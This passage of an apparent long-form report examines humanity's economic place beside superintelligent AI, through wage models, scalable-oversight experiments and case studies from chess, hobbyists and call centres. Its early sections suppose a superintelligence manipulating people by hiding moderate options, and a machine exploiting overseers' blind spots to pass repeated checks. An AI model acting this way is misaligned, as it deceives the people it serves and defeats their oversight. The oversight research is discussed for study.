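Economists have studied a problem much like the one in the fifth memoir. In Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (2024), a principal lets an agent choose from a list of permitted actions, but she can list only actions she knows about. The agent knows about more actions than she does, and he prefers higher ones than she does. He can tell her about more actions before she writes the list.

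Under certain conditions, an agent who knows the options better than the person he acts for does best by hiding the moderate ones. For example, a manager might let her buyer spend up to £500 on a machine if she knew the whole market. The buyer likes expensive machines, so he conceals everything between £300 and £700. She must now either set the limit at £300, which is too little for some jobs, or allow £700. If the harder jobs matter enough to her, she allows £700, and the buyer can spend more than she would have let him if she had known about the other machines. Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors and found that those who knew less about finance were offered fewer products, and that the products seemed more extreme to them.

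If a superintelligence wanted something slightly different from what people wanted, it could get much of its own way without breaking any rule, just by choosing which options to mention. It would have no reason to do this if it wanted exactly what they wanted.

Auster and Pavoni find that the principal can benefit from letting the agent propose new actions after he learns what the job requires. People could likewise have a machine ask permission whenever it found a better option. But the principal in the model fully understands every option as soon as the agent reveals it. Someone who could not understand a machine's proposal would have to rely on that machine's description of it, or on another machine's.

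### Asking a second machine

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

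Participants chose between two answers before and after reading. Debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Talking to a single AI that argued for one answer, and for the wrong one half the time, did not help. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more heavily, gave the best result, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. The debates also seemed to improve answers to related questions, but that gain could easily have been due to chance.

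This is an improvement, but 58 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. People could also understand the questions, so the participants lacked facts, not concepts. Using a weaker AI as the judge may not solve the problem, since debate gave weaker models no consistent benefit.

Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the AI grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports an earlier study of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for sabotage hidden in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but oversight succeeded less often in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

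People can also check a claim repeatedly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out guarantees for a person who questions a single AI, based on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries the check out wrongly. If those figures were 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim would survive one round at most 40 per cent of the time. It would survive five independent rounds about one per cent of the time:

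0.4^5 ≈ 0.01

A machine that knew a person's blind spots could make the rounds far from independent, by exploiting the same weakness every time.

Another approach is to split a hard question into easier ones. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), this still helps if people can judge each part more easily than the whole. But some parts will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how important an experiment is. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods on the systems it releases.

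### Guessing what people would want

Sometimes a machine could not get a useful answer by asking. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants to avoid manipulating people but can predict how they will respond to anything it says. It might know that a person would approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way, so it would be choosing the answer when it chose how to ask. It might also be considering an interaction too complicated to explain to anyone.

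The machine would then have to decide for itself what counts as manipulation. Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend such a concept to new cases, though people care a great deal how this is done. So he wants AIs to reason about these cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. This is close to the Council's job, but he does not expect AIs to do it perfectly and wants them to ask people whenever they can.

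Families face a milder version of this problem when a relative is too ill to choose a treatment. In 2006 David Shalowitz and his colleagues combined 16 studies that had asked patients what they would want in various situations and asked their chosen representatives to guess. The representatives were right 68 per cent of the time, even though they knew the patients well and both groups could understand the treatments. A superintelligence might be much better at guessing, but if people could not understand the options, nobody could check its guesses by asking them.

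It would still know far more about people than the Council knows about ants, because people have left a long, often untidy record of arguments about how old concepts apply to new things. In 1928 the United States Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a "search" under the Constitution, and it did not reverse that decision until 1967, even though everyone involved understood telephones. A machine that had to extend human concepts to things nobody understood would probably make mistakes too, so it would have good reason to begin with changes that people could undo.

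## Would far more capable agents pay people to work?

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still hire them if their work was worth more to it than their pay. This could happen even if it did every job better than any human, because of comparative advantage, an idea that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Someone has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other things to produce it than anyone else would.

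### Chips and meals

Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour making either computer chips or meals:

| | Chips in an hour | Meals in an hour | Chips given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The AI is 100 times as good as the person at making chips and 25 times as good at making meals. But the AI gives up two chips for every meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a chip. She therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, and the AI has one in chips.

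If the AI and the person trade one chip for one meal, both gain. Without the trade, the AI would have to give up making two chips to make the meal, and the person would have to give up making two meals to make the chip. The trade would help the AI even if it were a thousand times better at both jobs.

### A worker has to live on something

The example leaves out what the person needs to stay alive, such as land to grow her food and energy to cook it and heat her house. Suppose the same land and energy could run machines that make 3 meals an hour. If she had to rent the land and energy at the market price, she would owe the equivalent of 3 meals an hour but make only 2. A higher price for meals would not help her, because the machines' meals would sell for more too, which would raise her rent. She would still have a comparative advantage in making meals, but her work would not pay for the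 land and energy she needs.

The example also assumes that the AI has only one hour to work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because there is only one of her and she earns more in court. But anyone with a suitable computer can copy an AI. With enough copies, AIs would make both chips and meals, and nobody would pay more than 2 chips for a meal, because that is what an AI gives up to make one. The person's hour would then be worth at most 4 chips, which an AI makes in 2.4 minutes.

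Copying would not necessarily make her poorer. If AI time became cheap, meals would become cheap too, and in this example 4 chips would always buy her 2 meals. She would become poorer if the copies used so much land and energy that food and housing did not get cheaper along with her labour.

### What happened to the horses

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, and pulling was still what they did best.

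The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, blames horses' decline on the cost of keeping them. Feed was getting cheaper, he says, but stables took up valuable city land and caring for horses took time. When cars and lorries arrived, people found more profitable uses for that land and time. This explanation fits city horses well, but most horses lived on farms, where feed probably mattered more than he allows. At the peak, about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland went to feeding horses and mules, or more than three acres for each animal. A farmer who bought a tractor could use those acres to grow food for people, much as the landowner in the example could give the land to machines.

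The comparison with horses is too gloomy because people can own land and pass laws to protect themselves, at least for as long as they control their governments. Horses had neither power, so their owners decided how many to breed. Today the United States has more than 6 million horses, which people keep mostly for riding, sport and company.

### Could people trade with ants?

People who doubt that a superintelligence would hire us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks or looking for smoke inside walls.

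Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She allows $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a dead bandicoot, a small marsupial, in a few weeks. If the animal weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the ants remove about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could clean its floor for $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

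According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them for it. They may also lack the memory to keep a bargain. If they understood that leaving our kitchens would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would benefit immediately.

This obstacle would probably not exist between a superintelligence and people, since we can already talk with today's AI models. If a machine thought a million times faster than we do, a one-second pause in the conversation would feel like eleven and a half days to it, but it could use a slower program to talk to us. People also would not have to understand the purpose of their work, just as a bricklayer can build a bank without knowing what a derivative is. Grace points out that trade does not require all of the cleverer side's concepts, and that even "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful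 message. However, that message is closer to a threat than a job offer, and it would not provide anyone with a living.

The comparison with ants is also misleading in a less comforting way. Ants can get into places we can't, but there may eventually be nothing that people can do and machines can't. Grace accepts that people would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Hiring people also takes effort. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of very capable AI, including the assumption that trading takes no time or effort. In the example of chips and meals, an hour of the person's work saves the AI at most 2.4 minutes. If the AI needed 3 minutes to explain the job and check the result, it would be better off doing the work itself.

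### Paid for the computing power they save

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect the question about ants to a model by Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

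Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or maintaining roads, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, which does not. He proves that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People can't specialise in one kind of bottleneck work and leave the rest to AI, as in Ricardo's theory, because if only people produced energy, for example, their number would limit the energy supply and hold back the whole economy. Supplementary work could stay entirely human if people did it cheaply enough.

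In the long run, a worker who competes with AI earns the value of the computing power that it would take to replace her. For the person making meals, that would be 2.4 minutes of AI time for each hour of work. People in supplementary jobs earn less than their replacement cost, because otherwise employers would replace them. Wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing along with the economy, and workers' share of total income shrinks towards nothing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. With eight billion people, the human share would be at most about

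8 × 10^9 × 10^18 ÷ 10^54 = 8 × 10^−27

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. He argues that if they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce exactly what they used to. Since markets in the model already use everyone as productively as possible, wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

That argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. People in the zone would need land and energy too, and the AI economy might outbid them. Restrepo admits this, but replies that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. This would help people who owned land, but not necessarily people who had only their labour to sell.

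In a published *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose from the remaining steps. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive the value of what they produced.

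Thompson and colleagues also doubt that full automation will come soon, but one of their examples is out of date. They noted that the best AI scored only 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while people averaged 62 per cent. An OpenAI model scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

### A race between machines and investment

Restrepo mainly describes where wages would end up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at how wages might get there. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank these by how much computing each one takes. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time. Because the economy needs all the tasks, the ones that only people can do limit how much the rest can produce, which keeps wages high.

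Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the economy more productive, and the new wealth pays for more machines, which make the remaining human work more valuable. But it also pushes workers into fewer tasks. Once there are more than enough people for the tasks that only people can do, the rest have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. This can happen even while machines still can't do some tasks.

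Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise nearly as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
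| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's chosen numbers, the "collapse" is a 64 per cent fall in the wage, from about 1.40 units to 0.50. In the two AGI scenarios, the wage then stays there while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years. The exact figures mean little because they depend on assumptions about quantities such as the productivity of machines that do not exist. The more informative result is that small changes in the assumptions lead to very different futures.

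A scarce natural resource makes the outlook for wages much worse. If a tenth of all income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. After 25 years people earn no more than machines, although some tasks still require people. If AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse. A government could also protect wages by slowing automation, but in the simulation the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could otherwise have produced.

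### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A subsistence wage just covers what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages could fall below it. He starts from a standard assumption that an employer pays a worker what one extra worker would add to output. With some made-up but reasonable numbers, his formula becomes

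```
wage = 0.6 × T × K^0.3 ÷ L^0.4
```

where *T* is the level of technology, *K* is the amount of machinery and buildings, and *L* is the number of workers, including AIs that can do everything a human worker can. If AIs increase the number of workers tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If machinery and buildings increase tenfold as well, it still falls by 21 per cent, because the workers and machines have to share the same land. Technology would have to improve by 26 per cent to make up for that.

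Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to keep wages from falling for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. But he doubts this can continue for ever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology slows, more AIs would mean lower wages.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and the survivors would be scarce enough to earn more. AIs would remove this protection. If an AI needed less energy than a person to do the same work, employers could keep adding AIs even after the wage fell too low for a person to live on.

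Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses about wages, and he stresses that people could still live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity. His long-run argument is strong if AIs can do all human work and nobody limits how much land and energy they use. The 20-year figure is much shakier, because it depends on how soon land and energy run short and whether customers will pay extra for a human.

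### Is computing power scarce enough?

Smith gives the best-known argument that wages could stay high. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could provide an hour's medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 of value. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith adds that if AI made society enormously rich, people might happily pay $2,000 for the human doctor's appointment.

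The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Smith suggests that computing power is such a limit, since human brains and muscles don't need chips. He points out that the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, so turning energy into computing power is difficult and expensive.

For now, the supply of chips limits how much work AI can do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, compared with more than three billion human workers. But the same chips could run billions of copies of smaller, more efficient models, and the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years. Epoch measured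 this decline in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of robots that can do plumbing might fall much more slowly.

Smith rejects the claim that computing power will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He argues that however much of it there is, a richer society will find more valuable uses for it, so the cost of wasting it on a minor job will keep rising "without limit". Restrepo's model only partly supports him. In its basic version, where technology otherwise stands still, the value of a unit of computing power falls as computers multiply, then levels off above zero. People could still find work, but their wages would keep rising only if AI also kept improving technology.

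Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith accepts that if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford food. He mentions India's famines of the late 1800s, which farmers may have made worse by growing crops to sell elsewhere. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that his argument could support legal limits on the land and energy that data centres use. Barnett also expects that laws could protect human wages. Both think comparative advantage will give people work, but whether they can live on the pay depends largely on whether AIs compete with them for land and energy.

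### The jobs figures at the end of 2026

So far there is no sign that employment is collapsing. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But the country lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000, and unemployment fell partly because the workforce shrank by about 178,000. Hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent in a year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. AI may not be the cause, because employers also face high interest rates and inflation, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

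Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023. That averages about 5,000 a month over 42 months, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that the figure for October was only about 1,200. The effects are clearest in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, where young workers have had particular trouble finding jobs. Building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

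None of these numbers measures AI's effect very well. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and one that stops hiring junior staff won't appear in the layoff figures. The construction jobs may disappear once the data centres are finished. Goldman also expects that AI could eventually displace one worker in eleven, but that most of the layoffs will come in a recession, because companies have tended to put off such cuts until bad times (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

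Even perfect figures on the economy today would not let us predict what would happen once machines could do everything. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise for years before they collapse, so good news now does not rule out a collapse later. Similarly, the number of horses in the United States was close to a record in the late 1910s, about ten years after Ford began selling the Model T. Forecasts for the next few years have the same limitation. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Pay for office and other mental work is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster than it otherwise would. That would be a huge change in four years, but people would still be doing a great deal of work that AI could not.

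The unemployment rate may also be a poor warning sign. In Restrepo's model, everyone who wants a job can have one at some wage, so unemployment could stay at 4 per cent while pay fell below the cost of living. Earlier signs of trouble would be a fall in workers' share of national income, or land and energy prices rising faster than wages.

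## What places have people kept where machines outdo them?

Machines have outplayed the best chess and Go players for years. AI can also now do some hobbies and office jobs that once took people years of practice. How these people have fared is some of the best evidence about what place humans might keep beside a superintelligence.

### Two species in one flask

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in one flask with the same food, and one species died out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the principle that two species that live off the same scarce thing in the same way cannot both last. A species' niche is its way of living, including what it eats and where.

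The losing species can starve even if nothing attacks it. Suppose species A can maintain its numbers on 10 bacteria per drop of water, while species B needs 15. A will keep multiplying until it has eaten the bacteria down to 10 per drop, but B will start dying off once they fall below 15. A worker whom machines outbid for land would be in much the same position.

Gause also found two species that could live together. One ate bacteria in the open water, and the other ate yeast at the bottom. A weaker species can therefore survive by living differently from the stronger one, or by living off what the stronger one leaves.

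In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post he wrote with Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi thinks people and AIs could divide the Earth as grass and trees divide a mountain. Trees shade out grass lower down, but grass grows above the treeline, where it is too cold for trees. AIs would want sunny, dry land for solar panels, such as the Sahara, and Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people.

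But trees cannot grow above the treeline, whereas solar panels still work in cloudy places, only less well. At the pace of growth Binder expects, machines that had covered the best 65 per cent of the land would need the rest about seven months later. Bardi accepts that they could take it, but hopes they would find much better sunlight in space and not bother.

### Mice in the granary

House mice have lived off human food for about 15,000 years, though few people have wanted them to. In 2017 Lior Weissbrod and his colleagues reported, based on ancient mouse teeth from the eastern Mediterranean, that house mice pushed out a wild relative where hunter-gatherers settled for long periods. The wild species came back when people moved around more. The house mouse's niche was people's stored grain, and it has since followed that grain around most of the world.

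People could not easily live off a superintelligence the way mice live off us. Mice can live on our crumbs because they eat what we eat, but a machine that ran on electricity would leave behind warm air and old computer chips, which people can't eat. Mice also survive partly because killing every one of them is too much trouble, though people sometimes do it. To save native birds on the island of South Georgia, conservationists dropped poisoned bait from helicopters, and in 2018 they declared the island free of rats and mice. A superintelligence would presumably find such an extermination easier than we do.

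The comparison with mice is also too gloomy in one respect. People spend much of their time and money on what other people do, whereas mice offer one another only company and offspring.

### Chess after the machines won

A phone can now beat the world chess champion, and more people play chess than ever.

| | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Players on the international rating list | 15,139 (1993) | 502,209 (2025) |
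| Grandmasters | 547 (1993) | 2,168 titles awarded by 2026 |
| Chess.com accounts | 35 million (June 2020) | 277 million (November 2026) |

The first of these comparisons is much too favorable. The 1993 list stopped at a rating of 2000, which is very strong club level (Friedel, 2025, *Historical chess statistics (1)*). The list that Friedel counts in *Chess Statistics Today* (2025) goes down to 1400 and includes people who no longer play. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) reported in *Rating analytics* that inactive players outnumbered active ones in 2019. Grandmasters keep their title for life, so their total includes retired and dead players.

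Chess.com had 9.7 million users a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Board Report* (2026). Daily users are a better measure of how many people play than online accounts, since one person can open several. *State of Chess* (2026) counts 23,035,551 games on the site on 17 February, excluding games against programs. Every one of those players could have chosen to play a stronger program instead.

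People watch chess too. The chess teacher Levy Rozman had 5 million YouTube subscribers when Sherwood News described Chess.com's business. Top professionals do well out of this audience. ChessBase's *The new Prize Money ranking* (2026) reports that the game once barely paid enough to live on, but that most of the leading players are now millionaires. World Chess, a company that tracks prize money, lists 2,189 players in 442 tournaments. By 19 November the year's highest earner, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa, had won $666,229. But the Russian grandmaster Sergey Karjakin says in Life.ru's *Миллионы — только для избранных* (2026) that most professionals have fairly modest incomes.

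Machines probably did not cause most of this growth. Averre (2026), in *Chess is booming*, credits the pandemic, smartphones and *The Queen's Gambit*, a television drama about a fictional prodigy. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) adds attractions that are also human, the youngest world champion in history and a documentary about Judit Polgár. Chess programs helped a little by giving amateurs a free coach and spectators a running estimate of who was winning.

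Chess programs also gave players a new way to cheat. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a tournament toilet, and FIDE later took away his title. Competitive chess still works because organisers ban computer help and put much effort into enforcing the ban.

Figures for Go are less complete and less encouraging than those for chess. A 2016 survey by the International Go Federation estimated that about 20 million people played, mostly in East Asia. In Japan, an annual leisure survey counted more than 10 million players in the early 1980s but only about 2.5 million in 2015. AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol until 2016, so it can't have caused that fall, but its victory didn't bring Japan a boom like the one in chess either. Lee retired in 2019 and gave AI as one of his reasons, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity nobody could defeat.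 A game can evidently survive such a defeat, even though some people who built their lives on being the best at it lose heart.

### When a person could still help the machine

For some years after 1997, a team of a human and a computer could play better chess than any human or computer alone. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, introduced "advanced chess" the next year, in which each player used a program to test possible moves and then decided what to play.

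Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, against a field that included grandmasters with their own programs. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in which kind of position. In the same year, the correspondence player Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, the strongest chess computer of the time, in a match that lasted months.

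The partnership worked because the programs still had weaknesses that people could spot. Suppose a player overrules her program ten times in a game. If she is right seven times, she has improved its play. If the program gets better until she is right only three times, she would do better to leave it alone, unless she can tell in advance which three. By 2017 a program playing alone had won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-machine team came third. Correspondence chess still allows computers, and nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw.

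Other work seems to follow a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. People may therefore work alongside AI in many jobs for the next few years, but in chess the partnership was useful for less than two decades, and we shouldn't expect it to last for ever elsewhere.

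### The hobby that AI made too easy

Programmers write a video game in source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Some hobbyists enjoy working backwards from the instructions, rewriting the source code piece by piece until it compiles into exactly the same instructions as the original game. For years they tracked their progress on a website called decomp.dev.

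On 15 October 2026 the site's founder, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was shutting down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. Encounter wrote that reconstructing a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years, and that AI could now speed this up enormously. Encounter did not object to using AI carefully, but strangers were copying half-finished projects, having AI "finish" them and racing to release versions that barely worked. A rising completion percentage had kept volunteers going when each fraction of a point took real effort, but Encounter thought it had become "a hollow numbers game".

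The site has closed its public index and takes no new entries, but it still tracks existing projects, as Kicevski (2026) notes in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups have given up altogether.

One reason chess grew while this hobby fell apart is that a reconstructed game is useful to people who had no part in reconstructing it. Players want to run it on a new computer and don't much mind who did the work, so once a machine has finished the code, nobody needs it done again. Chess games don't add up to a product that a machine could finish, so two friends can still enjoy playing even after two programs have played a perfect game.

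Chess players can also keep machines out. A tournament can control who enters and has an arbiter to enforce its rules, while an open-source project invites anyone to copy its code and contribute to it. Jazzband, a group of programmers who let every member change their shared projects, had the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes its founder's explanation that such openness became unsafe when only one in ten AI-generated contributions was good enough. Correspondence chess is a useful test of whether excluding machines matters, because it is the same game as tournament chess without the ban on computers, and their use has made it much less competitive.

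However, the hobbyists can still have some of what they wanted. Encounter says in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) that the main purpose was always research, and that they loved the games and wanted to understand how they worked. Anyone can still take a game apart for that reason, just as people do jigsaws with the finished picture on the lid. But they can no longer count on feeling that others are waiting for the result, which may have been much of the fun for many of them.

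### Where call centre workers go

Call centres are a harder case, because people work in them for money and few would do it as a hobby. Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the last eight show a fall from a year earlier.

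Revelio Labs also followed workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs. About 11 per cent went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half ended up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. So many of these workers moved sideways into jobs that AI may affect next, and most did not move up to work that machines could not do.

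The fall is not happening everywhere. Philippine contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4 per cent, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that the economist Torsten Slok even thinks AI is helping overseas call centres grow. The accounts of decline and growth may both be right, since companies can cut staff in rich countries and send the remaining calls to cheaper ones. They rely on different data, and neither shows how many people the industry would have hired without AI.

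One study that The Straits Times cites found that AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, companies would need about 13 per cent fewer people:

1 − 1/1.15 ≈ 0.13

If cheaper service led customers to ask for 15 per cent more of it, nobody would have to lose their job. But that calculation applies to AI that helps a worker, so we can infer little from it about AI that can handle the whole call.

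In a 2024 survey by the research company Gartner, 64 per cent of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. But the company pays the wages and usually decides whether a person or a machine answers the phone. A preference for people protects a job only if those who hold that preference pay for the work themselves or can take their money elsewhere.

### Will people pay more for a human?

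People often say they value human work more, but they do not always pay more for it. In a 2025 experiment, the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of their roughly 650 readers that ChatGPT had written it and the other half that Brown had. Halfway through, readers could give up some of their payment for taking part to see the ending.

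The readers who knew that AI had written the story judged it less authentic and more predictable. Yet they gave up just as much money to finish it as other readers did, so the measured premium for a human author was about zero. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent of participants said they would have paid less for a story by AI. The study used only one story, and paying to finish something you have begun is different from choosing a book in a shop. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust surveys that only ask people what they would pay.

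The preference looks stronger when people want someone to care about them. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. AI wrote the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them found them more empathic and supportive. Participants found a reply less comforting if they even suspected that the supposed human had used AI. When people wanted emotional engagement and could choose, they consistently chose a human. The experiments did not measure how much people would pay for a human reply, so we cannot use them to estimate how many counsellors this preference would keep in work.

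Watches suggest that such a preference can survive, on a smaller scale, even when the machine's product is plainly better. A cheap quartz watch keeps better time than a mechanical one that costs a thousand times as much. When quartz arrived, the Swiss watch industry shrank from about 90,000 workers in 1970 to little more than 30,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since recovered to about 65,000 and earns most of its export income from mechanical watches. Buyers pay for the craft and the tradition, and also to have other people notice the watch. That last motive limits how widely the example applies, because not everyone can make a living from luxuries for the rich.

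### When nobody can tell

A premium for human work doesn't help the people who make it if buyers cannot tell which work is human. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people whether poems were by well-known poets or by ChatGPT. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers who did not know where the poems came from rated the AI's higher, but telling readers that a poem came from AI lowered their ratings. So the readers preferred human authorship itself rather than anything they could find in the text.

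That gives sellers a reason to lie. Suppose a buyer would pay £250 for a portrait by a human artist and £5 for one by a machine, and cannot tell them apart. An artist needs £200 to make the work worthwhile. If a share *q* of the portraits labelled "human" really are, the label is worth

250*q* + 5(1 − *q*)

to the buyer. This falls below £200 once *q* drops below about 80 per cent. If just over a fifth of the labels are false, then, honest artists can no longer charge enough and will begin to leave, which makes the remaining labels less trustworthy still. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using second-hand cars.

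Performers have some protection, since an audience can see a violinist's hands. So do teachers and carers who work in person, and chess players who have been screened with a metal detector. A novelist working alone has to rely on trust or on someone willing to inspect her drafts.

### Who is the customer?

Most of the places people have kept are ones where the person is part of what others want. A chess fan wants to know who will crack under pressure, and someone in grief wants a reply from somebody who understands loss. Keeping these places also requires a way to exclude machines, or at least to know when one is present. Where customers want only the result, such as a working copy of an old game or a corrected phone bill, being human has given workers little protection.

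Many more people can do these activities as a pastime than as a living. For each of the 2,189 chess players on the prize-money list, about 4,400 people use Chess.com on a typical day. Those millions need an income from elsewhere, and so do the viewers and sponsors who make the prizes possible. The same is true of watchmakers, poets and counsellors.

All of this demand comes from other people. Nothing in the history of chess suggests that the programs care whether we keep playing, and a superintelligence need not share our taste for human company. People also cannot live solely by selling that company to one another. A hundred villagers could pay each other for songs and chess lessons indefinitely, but somebody would still have to supply the village with food. If machines had bought the surrounding fields, the villagers would need something the machines wanted, or a claim on the land that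 the machines respected.

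## What would a lasting human place depend on?

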